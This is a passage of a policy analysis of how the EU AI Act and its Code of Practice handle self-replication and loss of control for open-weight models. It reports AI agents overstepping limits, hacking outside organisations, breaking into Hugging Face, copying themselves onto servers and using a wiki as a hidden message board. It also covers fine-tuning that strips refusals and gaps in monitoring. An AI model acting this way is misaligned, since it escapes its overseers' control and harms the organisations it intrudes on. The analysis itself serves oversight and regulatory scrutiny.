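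*Recital 112*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that early notice to the Commission is especially important for models planned for open-source release, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out afterwards. A developer can add monitoring to a closed model after launch, but people who have already downloaded an open model may never install an update. The Commission expects developers to estimate how much computing power a large training run will use before starting it, so it could learn of a planned release months ahead. However, the developer needs neither the Commission's approval nor a reply before publishing.

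### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from developing, supplying or using it. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

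The article does not mention self-replication or any particular test. A developer must decide which systemic risks its model might pose, but if the developer ignores replication, Recital 110 gives the Commission a strong reason to object. The voluntary Code of Practice contains more detailed commitments on testing and mitigation. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

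For an open-weight model, the security duty matters most before release, when the developer must prevent anyone, including the model itself, from taking the weights. After release, the public weights no longer need protection from theft, but the developer's own servers still do.

The duty to report incidents also works better for closed models. The Commission's answers list "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights among the breaches a developer must report. The developer of an open model has nothing comparable to report if the model copies itself from one stranger's computer to another. Such copying would count as a serious incident only if it led to certain harms, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and even then the developer might never hear about it.

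### Two open-weight models compared

Suppose two companies based outside the EU each publish a language model in the EU in December 2026. The first model took 8×10^24 operations to train and the second took 2×10^25. Both models are free of charge and have licences that meet the Commission's conditions. The Commission has not designated the first as posing systemic risk.

The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Both models are far above that level, but only the second exceeds 10^25.

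| Duty | Model at 8×10^24 | Model at 2×10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | Yes |
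| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | Yes |

The first company does not have to test its model for self-replication. If outside researchers later showed that the model could spread between servers, the Commission could consider designating it, but the weights would already be public. The company could also cross the threshold itself with slightly more than 2×10^24 further operations, because the Commission counts later training by the same developer as part of the same model.

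The second company very probably does have to consider self-replication, and would struggle to do so credibly without a test. The Act does not specify how many attempts to make, what equipment to give the model or what success rate is acceptable. If the model copies itself in the test, the company must mitigate any resulting systemic risk. It could delay publication, offer access only through its own servers, or argue that some other safeguard is adequate. The company decides, subject to the Commission's supervision, whether the result is a reason to withhold the weights.

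Suppose someone downloads the second model and retrains it to spread. A person who modifies a model can become its provider, with duties of their own, but the Commission's indicative threshold is a change that uses more than a third of the original training computation, here about 6.7×10^24 operations. A budget of $200 would have covered Lermen and colleagues' retraining of Llama 2-Chat. At $1 an hour, that rents an A100 processor for 200 hours, enough for about 2×10^20 operations at full speed, or roughly 1/30,000 of the threshold. The Commission might treat a cheap change differently if it greatly increased the risk. Unless it does, the person who makes the model dangerous has none of a provider's duties, though they could still be breaking laws against hacking.

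### Recall after people have copied the weights

Under *Article 93* (European Commission edition), the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, to mitigate that risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission asks for any of these measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there binding. A developer that does not comply with a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

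The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems in terms borrowed from ordinary product law. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching more people, and recall retrieves or disables units already in use. The developer of a closed model can do both by switching off access, but the developer of an open-weight model can only take down its own files and ask hosting sites to do the same, which is a partial withdrawal.

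A recall order would have to be issued very quickly to come before most downloads. At the rate Casper and colleagues report for gpt-oss-120b, a model would already have been downloaded about three million times if it were recalled 30 days after release. Many of those downloads would be repeats by the same users or by automated systems, but one working copy is enough to make more. The Commission's powers also concern the EU market, so a hosting site elsewhere might keep offering the files.

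A recall could still slow replication. Companies that follow the law would have a reason to stop using the model, so a copy would have fewer machines to run on unnoticed. If hosting sites removed the files, a copy could no longer download them from those sites, which is what a few of Air and colleagues' agents did. It would have to find another source or send its own weights, a large transfer that defenders have a better chance of noticing. Removing the files would not stop a copy that could do either undetected.

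The Commission's powers would be much more effective before a model's weights are published. Some developers sell access to a model first and publish the weights later. In between, the Commission could demand access, test the model for self-replication and ask the developer not to publish. The Act does not require staged release, so the Commission has this opportunity only when a developer chooses to release a model that way.

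### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, two weeks after the Commission issued its guidelines, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, is old enough to qualify. The later deadline can also cover newer releases, because the Commission treats all versions that one developer derives from the same large training run as one model.

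The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left this part of the Act largely unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 when the AI is part of a regulated product. The Commission's updated editions of Articles 51, 53 and 93 show no amendments, so the 10^25 threshold, the open-source exemption and the recall power all remain. However, CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and its underlying model. This does not cover an agent that someone else builds on downloaded weights.

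When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named loss of control among the large-scale harms that developers must address, and mentioned recent public concern about AI acting outside human control. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients, most of them companies not already in informal contact with the office.

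On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen. Regnier also discussed a report OpenAI had filed about agents using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay.

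The AI Office has few people to check what developers tell it. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office will therefore depend heavily on developers' own tests for self-replication.

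By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from development, and the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers. Whether the Act covers escapes during testing also matters for open-weight models, because their developers can prevent an escape only during private testing.

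## The EU Code of Practice: self-replication as something to assess

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't explain how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to comply. Of its three chapters, only Safety and Security deals with systemic risk, and it lists self-replication among the abilities a developer should consider when assessing a model.

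Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who use another method. But following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

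The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead drafting of the Safety and Security chapter. The three chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher; Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They worked on it for nine months and took comments from developers, civil society and other experts.

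### How the chapter classifies self-replication

Appendix 1.4 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must consider. They are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The appendix defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and gives eight possible causes, including self-replication.

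Recital 110 of the Act lists replication as a risk in its own right, whereas in the Code it is one possible cause of loss of control. A signatory must assess loss of control, but it could decide that deception or sabotage is a more important cause and focus most of its testing on that.

Replication appears again in Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. One of its 14 capabilities is to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". Others include offensive hacking, operating autonomously and evading human oversight, all of which a model might need to spread on its own. The appendix separately lists model propensities, including power-seeking and harmful resistance to having the model's goals changed.

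Appendix 1.3 also covers the circumstances in which people use a model, including "release and distribution strategies", access to computing power, and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails. A signatory that plans to publish weights should therefore assess how publication changes the risk, even if the model stays the same.

Publishing weights does not amount to loss of control under the Code's definition, because each person running a copy can still shut it down, even though the developer can no longer shut down every copy. People lose control when a copy runs on a machine whose owner doesn't know about it or can't get rid of it. The Code's definition is easier to meet than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*.

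The definition does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it can cover a worm that a person releases deliberately. The Code's entry on cyber offence also mentions "attack scaling", and a developer might reasonably assess a worm under both headings. The two assessments could have different results, because the developer sets separate limits for each risk.

NTIA had stopped analysing self-replication because there was too little evidence. Signatories to the Code, by contrast, recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. They must also estimate when one of their models will reach the next level of each specified risk, which gives them a reason to study self-replication before a model is capable of it.

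### One open-weight model through the process

Suppose the company from the earlier comparison that trained its model with 2×10^25 operations signs the Code and plans to publish the weights.

The company first writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. So the office should have the framework at least a week before the weights become public, but it may not have any test results by then.

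Loss of control is automatically on the list of risks a company must assess. The company must write "appropriate" scenarios of how it might happen, but decides how many and in how much detail. For an open-weight model, it might describe a criminal who retrains the model to spread between hacked servers, and an agent that copies itself to avoid interruption during a long task. A company that wrote only about a model sabotaging the laboratory that built it would miss both cases.

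Tests of the model must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what it can do, and the testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse it. For an open-weight model, that means also testing a version that does not refuse requests. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days to test for most risks.

That is enough time for a large replication test. With ten attempts running in parallel at the speed Air and colleagues measured, even the 718 attempts needed to rule out a success rate of one in 240 would take about one and a half to three days. The Code mentions sufficiently large samples as one sign of a sound evaluation but does not give a number.

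Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searches for them early and finds none, or the model qualifies as similar to one already judged safe. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate as a probability or as a rating such as "moderate".

The company must compare the results with its own criteria. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. It must explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for testing errors, improvements to the model after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The margin should be wider for an open-weight model because other people can improve it or remove its safeguards.

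The Code does not specify a tier for self-replication. Suppose a tested model copies itself to a new machine in 5% of attempts but cannot earn money. A cautious company might withhold the weights of any model that succeeds more than once in 240 attempts. A more permissive company might withhold them only if the model can also pay its own costs for a month. The cautious company would have to keep this model's weights private, while the permissive one could publish them, and both could be following the Code if they justified their criteria.

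METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a framework based on the Code can leave replication out of its tiers. METR proposed two tiers for loss of control:

- The AI research tier applies to a model that completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or that more than doubles researchers' speed.
- The sabotage tier applies to a model that could undermine safety-critical work inside the laboratory, for instance by helping itself to escape or by setting up hidden copies on the company's own computers.

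Neither tier depends on whether a model can establish copies on outside machines, although METR had pioneered tests of that ability in 2023. METR's chemical and biological tier rules out publishing the weights, but its loss-of-control tiers do not. METR presented the document as an example, not its ideal framework, and said developers could choose other tiers.

A signatory may update its framework if it records what changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A company could therefore loosen its replication criterion after seeing a test result, but it would have to explain the change. The Georgetown research group CSET (2025) argued that setting criteria in advance stops a company from adjusting its tolerance when it wants to release a model, but this is only partly true.

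The company may publish the model only if it finds the risk acceptable under its criteria. If it doesn't, it must take appropriate measures before going ahead. It can keep the model off the market, restrict how it offers the model, or add safeguards, and then assess the risk again. The Code's examples of safeguards include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

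A signatory can commit to withholding weights, but the Code specifies no test result that automatically requires this. The AI Office does not set the criterion or approve the decision in advance, but it can challenge a weak justification. The Commission also has separate powers under the Act to restrict a model.

The Code presumes that a company has divided responsibility for risk adequately if the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks from their own work, and at least one other executive, with no role in that work, supports and monitors them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this division because it was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification.

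The company must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. The report must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. This last requirement should cover a run in which the model copied itself.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim version must justify the release but need not contain the test results. For an open-weight model, people could therefore have copied the weights widely before the full results arrive.

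### Safeguards that must survive retraining

Signatories must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code names fine-tuning attacks as an example of that pressure. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which is how researchers removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat. How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Signatories must also test whether their safeguards can withstand such attacks.

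This part of the Code comes closest to restricting the publication of a model that can replicate. If the risk is acceptable only because the model refuses to copy itself, the model has to keep refusing after strangers retrain it, and current models generally don't.

Filtering the training data is more promising for some risks. METR's example framework calls for removing hazardous chemical and biological information from the data, and someone who downloads the model cannot restore that knowledge by switching off a filter. Replication is harder to prevent this way because much of it is ordinary computing work, such as moving files, installing software and starting a server, and a model without those skills would be much less useful to programmers.

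To publish the weights, a developer would therefore usually have to show that the model can't replicate well enough to be dangerous, even after retraining, or that people could contain its copies. If it can show neither, withholding the weights is the most dependable safeguard on the Code's list, although the word "initially" doesn't specify when the developer could publish them.

### Exemptions for weaker and similar models

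Signatories must protect their models from theft, including theft by the model itself. Appendix 4.4 requires measures to reduce the risk of this self-exfiltration, such as sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model.

The exemption for weaker models is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. A model could be worse at mathematics and languages than the best open model but better at running servers. If it were treated as inferior overall, it would be exempt from the security requirements even though it might be better at replicating. The exemption covers only security, so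 the developer would still have to assess loss of control.

A different exemption concerns "similarly safe or safer" models. The developer compares a new model with a reference model that has either been through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code's publication. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if:

- the developer foresees no materially different scenario for that risk
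- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- no known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially.

The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. It also has fewer duties to give outsiders access after release and to publish summaries.

A developer should not be able to use a closed model as the reference for its open version, even if their scores are identical. Strangers can retrain the open version and nobody can switch it off centrally, so the scenarios are different. The exemption fits better when a company publishes a slightly weaker successor to its own earlier open model.

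Even then, the reference model may never have been tested for replication. An older model can qualify without the Code's full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Researchers might later show that the older model can replicate itself. If it loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped, but the newer model's weights would still be in circulation.

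The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code assumed that the whole chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and suggested several remedies, including a higher threshold and an official statement that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Limiting the duties this way would spare companies unnecessary work, but it could also exclude an open model that trails the frontier and can still replicate.

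### Monitoring a model on other people's computers

After release, signatories must gather information about what their models can do and how people use them. The Code suggests user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. Developers can log what a closed model does on their own servers, but for an open model they depend mostly on what other people report or publish.

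Open weights make independent testing easier. Signatories must generally give enough outside evaluators free access to the strongest version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and publishing the weights can count as access. Outsiders who have the weights can test for self-replication repeatedly without going through the developer's systems. Signatories also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

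Under the Code, a developer that learns of a serious change must update its Model Report. The Code's examples of reasons for an update include further training, new tools, and incidents or near misses involving a similar model. So if outsiders gave an open model the ability to replicate, the developer might have to revise its risk assessment.

### Exfiltration without secure storage

The Code defines "(self-)exfiltration" as the access or transfer of weights "from their secure storage by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". It counts this as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved.

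For an open-weight model, this rule works only before release. After release, the public files are not in secure storage, and anyone who downloads them has permission to do so.

Other reporting rules fill part of this gap. The five-day deadline also covers serious breaches involving cyberattacks, so it would apply if an open model broke into a company's server to install itself, as agents did in the experiments by Air and colleagues. It would probably not apply to the replication that Pan and colleagues tested, where the model copied itself to a device it could already reach. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment.

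| What happens | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies its weights out of the developer's storage before release | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| After release, a copy installs itself on a rented server and does no damage | Report within five days, because the weights left secure storage | No exfiltration, so probably no report |
| After release, a copy breaks into a company's server and installs itself | Report within five days | Report within five days if the breach is serious |
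| Copies seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure | Report within two days | Report within two days |

The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. For an open model, that would probably require a victim or researcher to identify the model and contact the developer. Signatories must watch the news and research for incidents and tell users and downstream companies how to report them, but someone whose computer is running an unwanted copy may have no connection with the developer.

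A harmless outbreak might still count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. After a near miss, the developer may have to revise its Model Report, but the only deadline is "within a reasonable amount of time". A warning about a replicating system would be most useful at the harmless stage, because there may still be few enough copies to find and remove.

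The AI Office could close much of this gap by treating the unauthorised installation of a working copy as reportable, whether or not the weights came from secure storage. That rule would cover both open and closed models. It would need an exception for the automatic copying that ordinary cloud services do, and it still wouldn't help developers discover unreported copies.

### Who has signed and what they have disclosed

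The European Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the full Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories do not develop models large enough for that chapter to apply to them.

Several important publishers of open weights have not signed the Code. Meta refused to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine leading AI companies, found no public position on the Code from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, three Chinese developers of open-weight models. The Act still applies to any models they place on the EU market, but they have not promised to follow the Code's process.

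Mistral, a French company that publishes its models' weights, signed the Code but had not published a safety framework by the time the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish one and had not done so. Outsiders therefore have no published criterion for replication from Mistral to examine. Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework privately, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticised this part of the Code for limiting public scrutiny.

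Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5 states that "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. This is reasonable when a hospital or bank builds a product on the model, but it doesn't work for a copy that has installed itself without permission, because nobody has agreed to be its deployer. If the model has systemic risk, Mistral also has to assess loss of control before release and can't leave that to its users.

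OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b, discloses more. It has published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it runs a broad set of tests. However, that ranking concerns its closed flagship models and does not show how well it tested its open weights for replication. Even a detailed framework may not show what a company would do with a worrying result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found their commitments too vague to predict their decisions.

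OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. That is hard to reconcile with the Code, which commits signatories to having a process for reporting them to the AI Office. In July 2026, after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Benifei might not have known of any confidential report to the AI Office, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

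## Critics of the EU rules, from both directions

The Code went through three published drafts before the final text of July 2025, and each drew criticism. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, wanted the drafters to remove loss of control from the mandatory risks. Some civil society groups thought speculative dangers were drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, and others thought the Code left developers too free to release dangerous models. Nearly all of these critics wrote about loss of control in general or about the Code as a whole. They rarely discussed self-replication, although it became more prominent in the text as drafting went on.

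### The wording from November 2024 to July 2025

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft required signatories to treat six risks as systemic. One was loss of control, which the drafters described in a single line about the "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". They listed self-replication separately, under "dangerous model capabilities".

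The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* renamed the risk "loss of human oversight" and gave examples, such as a model that evades oversight or tends to deceive. Self-replication was not one of the examples, but it stayed in the list of capabilities, whose heading no longer included the word "dangerous".

The name had changed back by March 2025, when the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, included self-replication in its description of loss of control. The draft also listed intentionally modifying a model or bypassing its safeguards as possible causes of losing control, which covers a stranger retraining published weights.

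| Version | Name of the risk | Where self-replication appears | Harms to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Loss of control | List of "dangerous" capabilities | Large-scale illegal discrimination is mandatory, others optional |
| December 2024 | Loss of human oversight | List of capabilities | Large-scale illegal discrimination is mandatory, others are for consideration |
| March 2025 | Loss of control | Description of the risk, and list of capabilities | All are for "potential consideration" |
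| July 2025 | Loss of control | Possible causes of the risk, and list of capabilities | Part of the general search for risks, but not among the four specified ones |

Some of the December changes match objections that critics had just made. Hugging Face complained in *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments on the first draft, that loss of control had no clear definition, and the drafters then expanded the description. The company also argued that using AI to automate AI research was not a risk in itself. The drafters stopped listing it as a separate risk, made it an example of lost oversight, and added a note that capabilities are not risks in themselves. They had received 354 submissions on the first draft and didn't say whose comments had persuaded them.

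The drafters said they restored the old name in March because stakeholders had told them it was clearer. But they gave no specific reason for adding self-replication to the description, saying only that they had refined and expanded the descriptions generally. They may have added it because naming particular behaviours made a vague category easier to test.

### Hugging Face's case against a speculative risk

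Hugging Face made the fullest argument that open developers should not have to assess loss of control. In December 2024 it called the risk "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model at this time". In March 2025, responding to the third draft in *EU AI Act*, it described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. Neither post mentions self-replication.

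Hugging Face's argument would hold even if loss of control were possible. Hugging Face accepted that developers could measure and reduce the risk of cyberattacks, because people can describe specific ways the harm would happen. It thought nobody could do the same for loss of control, so developers had no scientifically agreed way to show that they had been careful. A large company could still run some related tests and report the results, but small and open developers, who depend on methods that many groups share and check, would face what Hugging Face called "an impossible challenge".

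Hugging Face also suspected that the largest developers had shaped the list. Several had already published safety frameworks on the same subjects, so they could be expected to accept a code covering them. Hugging Face wanted independent researchers to study the risks first, perhaps directed by the AI Act's scientific panel, with developers supplying information. Its own examples of systemic risk included widespread outages caused by faulty AI-written code, like the outage that followed a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024.

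The drafters' FAQ cited research on loss of control. Hugging Face replied that most of this research came from companies that benefit when their models seem powerful, that it described models in overly human terms, and that outsiders knew too little about the systems or their training data. The concern about commercial motives is reasonable, although Hugging Face also has an interest in how freely developers can publish models.

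These objections are weaker when applied to self-replication. METR had published a detailed threat model for rogue replication a month before Hugging Face wrote that loss of control lacked one. The threat model gives evaluators steps to test, though it isn't evidence that rogue replication will happen. Evaluators can also establish whether a working copy is running on another machine much more easily than whether a model is deceptive. METR is a non-profit, so the point about companies promoting their products doesn't apply to it in the same way, and outsiders can repeat experiments on open-weight models.

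Safety researchers have conceded part of the complaint about definitions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), introduced in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, starts from the problem that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control". Hugging Face could also point out that each signatory sets its own limit for replication, so a developer can't know in advance which result the AI Office will find convincing.

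The comparison with science fiction also weakened in 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without authorisation. However, the incident is better evidence of models exceeding their permissions than of self-replication.

### What the duty would cost an open developer

The drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk, so their main reply on cost was that few developers would have to pay it. The drafters also intended the Code to include simpler procedures for small companies.

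Hugging Face doubted both points. It observed that small teams were reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on models and tools that others had published. It also noted that "proportionate" in the third draft mostly meant proportionate to the risk, which doesn't help a small developer whose model is as capable as a large company's. By July the drafters had partly accepted this view, warning that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

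The computing for a replication test would cost little compared with training. Each attempt needs hardware for both the original and the copy. The 718 attempts needed to rule out a success rate of one in 240 would cost about $3,600 to $11,500 at the speeds and rental prices that Air and colleagues report for their largest open model. Testing a model that needs four times as much hardware would cost up to about $46,000.

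Training a model with 10^25 operations costs roughly $9 million if an A100 processor rents for $1 an hour and runs at full speed. Real training runs are less efficient and cost more, so computing for the replication test would add at most about half a percent to the training cost, even for the larger model.

Most of the expense comes from building a secure test environment, retraining the model so that it doesn't refuse, writing the risk scenarios and dealing with outside evaluators. A university consortium using donated processors might have enough computing power to cross the threshold but lack the staff for this work.

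Shared tests would reduce that burden. Hugging Face objected that in December the drafters had encouraged larger developers to share evaluations, but in March they discouraged it. In the final text, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also recognise that small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply, such as exemptions from some reporting. Neither statement guarantees that a small developer will find a ready-made replication test.

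The drafters never settled how the duties should differ for open models. In November they asked how developers could monitor weights after releasing them without major side effects for users. In March they wrote that commitments might need adapting, because developers who freely release weights have different tools for assessing and reducing risk. They also praised what open-source models had contributed to safe AI. Open developers still had to assess loss of control.

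As a compromise, Hugging Face proposed moving loss of control, along with weapons and manipulation, to the list of optional risks until the Code's first review in two years. Large developers worried about loss of control could keep researching it. The drafters rejected the proposal and kept loss of control among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

### Meta's refusal and the charge of over-reach

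On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the final Code, Meta announced that it would not sign. In a statement reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also agreed with European businesses that over-reach would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt companies that wanted to build on them.

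Kaplan mentioned neither loss of control nor self-replication. Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights at the time, but nothing in the quoted statement supports reading its refusal as a rejection of this part of the Code. Other businesses raised similar general objections. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, described some provisions as overly complex, inflexible or beyond the Act's requirements, and warned that they would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit.

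The European Commission answers the charge of overreach by pointing out that the Code is voluntary. In its published questions and answers, it maintains that the Code helps developers meet their existing duties under the Act and creates no new ones.

On self-replication, the Commission has the better argument. Recital 110 of the Act already listed models making copies of themselves, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave unintended problems of control as an example of systemic risk while the Code was still in draft. Even without the Code, a developer of a model with systemic risk would have had to consider self-replication.

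Kaplan's complaint is stronger against the Code's specific terms. Article 55 does not require companies to hire outside evaluators, report a breach within five days or give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. A company can refuse these terms by not signing the Code, but Kroet reported that non-signatories would face more inspections, so the Code puts pressure on them too. Whether that pressure amounts to a new obligation is a legal and political question that better evidence about replication would not settle.

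### Harms to fundamental rights

CDT Europe, a Brussels group that campaigns for human rights in technology policy, objected to the priorities in the Code's first draft. Its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) argued that developers would concentrate on whatever the Code listed, even if the list was officially incomplete. The drafters had put cyberattacks and weapons at the top and discrimination at the bottom. They had left out privacy and sexually abusive images, although researchers had already documented those harms.

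CDT Europe described loss of control as "quite fuzzily conceptualised" and lacking clear evidence of severe risk. It argued that time spent on this risk might leave less for harms that people could already observe, especially at small companies and collaborative open-source projects. It asked the drafters to list the least speculative risks first or state that the order had no significance. Its passage on speculative risks doesn't mention self-replication.

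CDT Europe cited Kapoor and colleagues' paper on marginal risk and the NTIA report to support its claim that evidence was lacking. These are reasonable sources on weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, but poor ones on loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues considered only intentional misuse, and NTIA set loss of control aside in an endnote, so neither looked for evidence of self-replication.

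In the December draft, loss of human oversight moved from third place to last. The drafters also added privacy and sexually abusive images to the risks that signatories should consider. But in March they removed discrimination from the mandatory list, leaving only cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

In Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), eight people who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission vice-president responsible that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed in the Act. Their examples of harms that the most influential models could cause included foreign interference in elections, discrimination and restrictions on access to information.

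Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused the test for which models come under the rules with the question of which risks those models pose. In their view, the Act uses a model's capabilities or reach to decide whether it has systemic risk. If it does, the developer must assess all of the model's systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

The letter doesn't mention loss of control or self-replication, and the signatories did not ask the drafters to remove anything. Their reading could strengthen the duty to test for replication, because a developer could no longer easily avoid testing by arguing that weaker models can copy themselves too.

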